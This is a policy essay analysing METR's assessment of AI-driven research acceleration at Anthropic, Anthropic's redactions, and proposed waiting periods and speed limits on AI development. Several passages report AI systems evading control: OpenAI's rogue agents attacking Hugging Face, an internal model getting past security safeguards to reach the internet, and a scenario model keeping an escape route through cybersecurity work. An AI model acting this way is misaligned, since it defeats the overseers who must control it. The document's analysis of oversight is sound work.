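METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though it could use Anthropic's models for free. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that METR saw scores for unreleased models but did not ask to try the models.

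Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This conclusion covers well-specified tasks, those with a clear goal and a gradable result. A speed-up closer to 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them.

The main public evidence for the speed-up is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines results from many benchmarks. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before. METR's 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than others do.

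Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump in the spring of 2026 and otherwise steady progress. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) Newer internal models make a lasting acceleration look more likely. Outsiders who must wait for a release will therefore notice a change in speed later than the company does.

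METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, although other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much AI had contributed. One researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to set up, and that they now tried far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

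METR published the assessment on 5 November, 85 days after starting work. At OpenBrain's multiplier of 50, those 85 days would amount to more than 11 years of research time. They would also take up most of the decision window in the race ending.

### What Anthropic kept private

Anthropic had the right to redact any information not already public. METR writes in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence the auditors had found most informative. Anthropic told them it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees Anthropic's safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

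The missing evidence includes estimates of algorithmic progress, which would be the most direct evidence for the multiplier, and details of possible bottlenecks. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating further over the next year. This is one of the most important findings for estimating how long decision windows will stay open, but outsiders cannot verify it. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety before METR had reached a conclusion.

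METR criticised the risk report that Anthropic published in August. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated from the private data that one leading indicator implied a figure of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

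In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey too small and too coarse to reveal much about the risk.

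*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes Anthropic's threshold for accelerated progress. Anthropic meets it if the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. In early November, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thought Anthropic had already met it. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic agreed, but based its conclusion on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what current models had achieved.

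Counting expected progress lets a company give warning before the acceleration happens. But if Anthropic had already crossed the threshold on 15 July, it took 118 days to tell the public. That delay, like the one with OpenAI's rogue agents, came in noticing and reporting the problem, before anyone had to meet about it.

### How Anthropic compares with OpenBrain

METR's figure of 2 covers all progress, including gains from computing power, and compares it with a period when AI was already helping a little, so it is not a multiplier in the scenario's sense.

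The scenario assumes that computing power accounts for half of ordinary progress, which allows a rough conversion. If ordinary progress has a rate of 1, computing power and algorithms contribute 0.5 each. If the total doubles to 2 and computing power still contributes 0.5, algorithms must contribute 1.5, three times as much as before. The multiplier is therefore 3 if AI caused the whole increase. If AI caused 80% of it, algorithms would have contributed 0.7 without AI, so the multiplier is 1.5 ÷ 0.7, or about 2.1.

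| Overall speed-up | Multiplier if AI caused all of it | Multiplier if AI caused 80% of it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 3 | 2.1 |
| 3 | 5 | 2.8 |

In the scenario, OpenBrain's multiplier is 1.5 in early 2026 and 3 in January 2027. If it rises smoothly, it reaches about 2.5 in October 2026, between the two estimates for Anthropic. Mowshowitz places METR's finding several months ahead of the scenario. That is right if AI caused the whole acceleration, or if OpenBrain's multiplier stays at 1.5 until Agent-2 arrives. Otherwise, Anthropic is roughly on the scenario's schedule or slightly behind it.

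If research moves 2.1 to 3 times as fast as normal, a danger that would normally be a year of research away arrives in 122 to 174 days. That is longer than the 78 days OpenAI needed to deal with its agents.

Several larger numbers have also come out of Anthropic, but they measure different things:

| Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 8 times | Code that contributors merged per day in the second quarter of 2026, compared with 2021 to 2024 |
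| 12 times | How much faster staff said they did their own work with the best internal model, in informal polls in October |
| 26% | Share of AI research and development that Claude led in August, up from under 1% in February |

Kwa (2026) argued that eight times as much code implies that coding agents alone more than doubled what each researcher could accomplish. The inference holds only if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree with the conclusion.

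The 26% comes from Anthropic's September post on measuring the pace of AI development. Anthropic based it on ratings by its own models, and humans still supervised the work. If Claude did all of that 26% instantly but gave no help with the rest, research would go only 1.35 times faster by Amdahl's law, because people would still have to do the other 74%. Most of a twofold speed-up would therefore have to come from help with work that humans lead.

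Cotra explains how a twofold speed-up in overall progress could fit with a twelvefold speed-up in staff's own work. Computing power is growing at its old pace, so algorithms have to improve two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Progress in algorithms depends on researchers' labour and on computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour increases, progress grows with the square root of labour, so researchers have to get four to nine times as much done. New ideas also become harder to find, so Cotra raises the estimate to about ten times. The estimate is very uncertain, but it suggests that staff may be right about their own work while the company's models improve only twice as fast. Using 10 or 12 as the multiplier would greatly exaggerate how quickly decision windows are shrinking.

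It is harder to judge whether the multiplier will soon reach 25 or 50. Cotra calculates that, if the acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Tom Davidson, whose estimate of *r* was much lower than the scenario's, writes in *Updates from METR report* (2026) that the finding is strong evidence that AI will automate research sooner, but weaker evidence that progress will keep accelerating afterward. A twofold speed-up without more computing power rules out the view that experiments are already a severe bottleneck. They could still become one later, and some algorithms may work only at a larger scale of training.

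### From the open letter to the waiting period

Employees at the companies called for a slowdown before their leaders acted. In July 2026, employees signed an open letter asking the American government to prepare to control the speed of research, but the letter did not set a limit.

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) quotes his appeal to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". He had thought the 2023 open letter calling for a pause was premature. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) says he changed his mind because AI was now helping to build its successors across the industry and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face.

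The essay proposed three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees, democratic governments would work with industry to control the pace, and the United States would seek to coordinate with China while keeping its export controls. *Anthropic wants to slow AI down* (Vonk, 2026) notes that Anthropic committed only to the first. That step could shorten the time needed to notice and report a problem, but it would not slow research.

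Anthropic went further on 30 November. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes five principles for a federal law: risk assessments, independent testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI improving itself, and rules to pace development as a whole. The company also announced several steps of its own.

The most visible waiting period was a delay of at least six weeks, from November to January, before Anthropic began pretraining its next model. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from a huge amount of data. Amodei wrote that no incident had caused the delay and that Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that the delay could last longer if Amodei was not satisfied with progress by January.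 Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models until it improved its filters against misuse, and had limited one model's internal use while testing continued. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that more than 100 employees were moving to safety work.

Anthropic also adopted a waiting period as an experiment. After training a model that "advances the frontier", the company will wait 14 days before using it for research to make future models more capable (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). The wait could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

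Amodei wants a law to impose a longer waiting period. A passage in Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, proposes an initial wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could increase substantially. The wait would apply to frontier models with "significantly greater capabilities". Amodei also wants the government to be able to block internal training and use of models that pose an unacceptable risk, a power his June proposal left out.

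### What a waiting period guarantees

A 14-day waiting period guarantees evaluators 14 days to test a new model before it speeds up the company's research, whether the multiplier is 2 or 200. The wait is a standing rule, so nobody has to convene a meeting to start it. Its main limitation is that the company can continue working with its older models.

Suppose OpenBrain adopts the rule just before it finishes Agent-4. Agent-3 keeps doing capabilities research at a multiplier of 25, while Agent-4 would have raised it to 50. In 14 days:

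Agent-3 does 14 × 25 = 350 days of research.

Agent-4 would have done 14 × 50 = 700 days of research.

OpenBrain gives up 350 days' worth of research, but after the wait Agent-4 can do that much in 350 ÷ 50 = 7 calendar days. The 14-day wait therefore puts research only a week behind where it would have been. More generally, the delay is

length of wait × (1 − old multiplier ÷ new multiplier).

Longer waits in the same example give these results:

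| Wait | Research Agent-3 still does | Research Agent-4 would have done | Calendar delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 350 days | 700 days | 7 days |
| 60 days | 4.1 years | 8.2 years | 30 days |
| 90 days | 6.2 years | 12.3 years | 45 days |

The delay is much smaller when the new model is only slightly better. If a new version of Claude raised Anthropic's multiplier from 2.5 to 3, a 14-day wait would delay research by little more than two days. The evaluators would still have their full 14 days, but Anthropic would do 35 days' worth of research with the older model in the meantime. If the danger lay in that research rather than in the new model, the wait would offer much less protection.

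A company that improves its models continuously, as OpenBrain does from Agent-2 onward, would face a lasting lag if the rule covered every improvement. It would always be doing research with a model at least 14 days old. The faster its models were improving, the more this would slow it down. If the research speed depends only on which model the company uses, a lag would initially slow research by these amounts:

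| Wait | Multiplier doubles every year | Multiplier doubles every month |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 3% | 28% |
| 60 days | 11% | 75% |
| 90 days | 16% | 88% |

OpenBrain moves from the first of these rates to the second by August 2027. A fixed wait would therefore have little effect in the early stages and a large effect later, when committees have the least time. It would also slow the doubling, so the percentages would not stay as high as those in the last column.

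If the rule covered only large improvements, a company could avoid the lag by making many small ones and arguing that no single version had "significantly greater capabilities" than the one before. To prevent this, regulators would need to compare each version with the last one that had completed the wait, and keep an independent record of what each could do.

The new model can also do other work while the company waits. Anthropic's rule covers only research to improve capabilities, so Agent-4 could still have done alignment research and run OpenBrain's cybersecurity. Allowing the alignment research has an advantage, because the noise experiment that first raised suspicion involved Agent-4's work on it. But if Agent-4 had kept running cybersecurity, it would still have had the escape route it uses in the AI Futures Project's later scenario.

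How much overseers could do during a waiting period depends on how early they find a problem. A group as quick as Kennedy's advisers could finish its nine-day process within a 14-day wait if the warning came by day five. The 68 days at OpenAI between the agents' first message and the first stopped tests would fit within a 90-day wait but not a 60-day one. When the wait ends, the company can start using the model even if nobody has reached a decision. The government could prevent this with its proposed power to block internal use, but only if officials used it before the wait ended.

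### Six weeks or two to three days

Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous AI capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland thought this estimate was slightly too low, but still considered the delay much less important than a waiting period that lasted throughout the takeoff.

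The two figures measure different effects. If Anthropic starts pretraining six weeks later, a rival that does not wait gains up to six weeks on it. But Anthropic's researchers keep improving their algorithms during the wait, so they can train a better model in January than they could have in November. They can also use the computing power for other work. The industry therefore reaches dangerous capabilities almost as soon as it would have without the wait, even if Anthropic loses much of its lead.

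The delay also has purposes besides postponing capabilities. Anthropic could spend the six weeks protecting its model weights, which would matter even if dangerous capabilities arrived on schedule. Once a theft as quick as that of Agent-2 has begun, there is no time to improve security.

The AI Futures Project expects more from the waiting periods:

| Policy | Median delay before AI fully automates AI research | Median delay before AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
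|---|---|---|
| 14 days, throughout the takeoff | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days, from January 2027 | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

Lifland calls the assumptions behind the second row generous, since the modelled wait covers every incremental improvement. All the figures are medians of wide distributions and depend on the project's own model of takeoff. The project's forecasts of takeoff speed have changed considerably since 2025. In both the six-week estimate and the table, however, slowing the AIs' own contribution to research has a greater effect than delaying one training run.

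Some readers of *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) doubted that the training delay was a real sacrifice. One asked whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining some models and would now use its computing power for their later stages of training, as part of its normal cycle. Another replied that someone inside the company would probably expose a false public claim. A third pointed to the researchers who had moved to safety work. Embedded evaluators could settle the question by checking how Anthropic used its computers, which is similar to the check Anthropic cancelled during METR's assessment.

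### Slowing down or stopping

Amodei opposes a full stop, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the technology will bring great benefits, and that companies can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise.

He also argues that Anthropic can influence other companies by staying at the front. He asks new employees who chose Anthropic because of one of its safety practices to tell the companies they turned down why, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He admits that a leading developer also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that this is a bad trade-off, because rivals copy Anthropic's speed as well as its safety practices, and those practices remain far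 from adequate.

A LessWrong reader defended Anthropic's position with a rough calculation. If AI would go well 80% of the time if Anthropic built it first, but only 60% of the time if another company did, then Anthropic stopping alone would make the world less safe. The argument depends on those two guesses, and it is a reason for a single company to continue, but not for the industry to reject a pause that binds everyone.

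The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks Anthropic's offer is far too small. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometres an hour. Häggström had earlier compared Amodei's plan to slowing to 50, but after seeing the 14-day wait he revised the figure to 85. He supposes that once AI is improving itself, it might need six more generations to reach a decisive level. Six 14-day waits would add at most 12 weeks, and less if older models kept working during the waits.

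The AI Futures Project welcomes the waiting periods but wants a pause in AI research as soon as possible. Lifland writes that the pause would gain time and show China that the United States was serious about a deal. The two countries would then negotiate a long slowdown, such as the one in *AI 2040*, the team's plan to delay superintelligence by ten years. Research would resume only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race. American companies would then go as slowly as they could without losing, while the government tried to slow China down too.

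Lifland's main disagreement with Amodei is about how much time safety requires. Amodei thinks good choices could make the risks very small, and Lifland takes him to mean that a slowdown within the United States would probably be enough. Lifland thinks making the risks very small would take many years, because researchers are more than a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence. Amodei says the American lead over China is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. If Lifland is right, even using up the whole lead would not give researchers enough time, so he wants China to slow down too. A ten-year delay would also give institutions time to act at their usual pace. A law that took as long as the Dodd–Frank reforms would easily arrive in time in *AI 2040*, though it would be far too late to affect OpenBrain.

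The two also favour different ways to pace research in the meantime. Amodei is open to limits on computing power but prefers to block the training or use of more capable models until safety and security improve, which he thinks gives companies a reason to work on safety. Lifland prefers limits on the computing power that companies use for AI research. He argues that the science of risk assessment is still so weak that decisions to block a model will lead to disputes. Research would continue during the time these disputes take unless the government stopped it first, whereas a limit on computing power would already be in force.

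OpenAI has also slowed down. In September it delayed training its most powerful models after an internal model got past security safeguards and reached the internet without permission, according to Lotz. Altman and Brockman published their own essay on the same day as Amodei's, calling for humanity to keep control over its future. They proposed shared safety standards and limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence, with the limits changing over time. Such limits would give overseers more time only if companies that reached one had to stop and wait for a decision to raise it.
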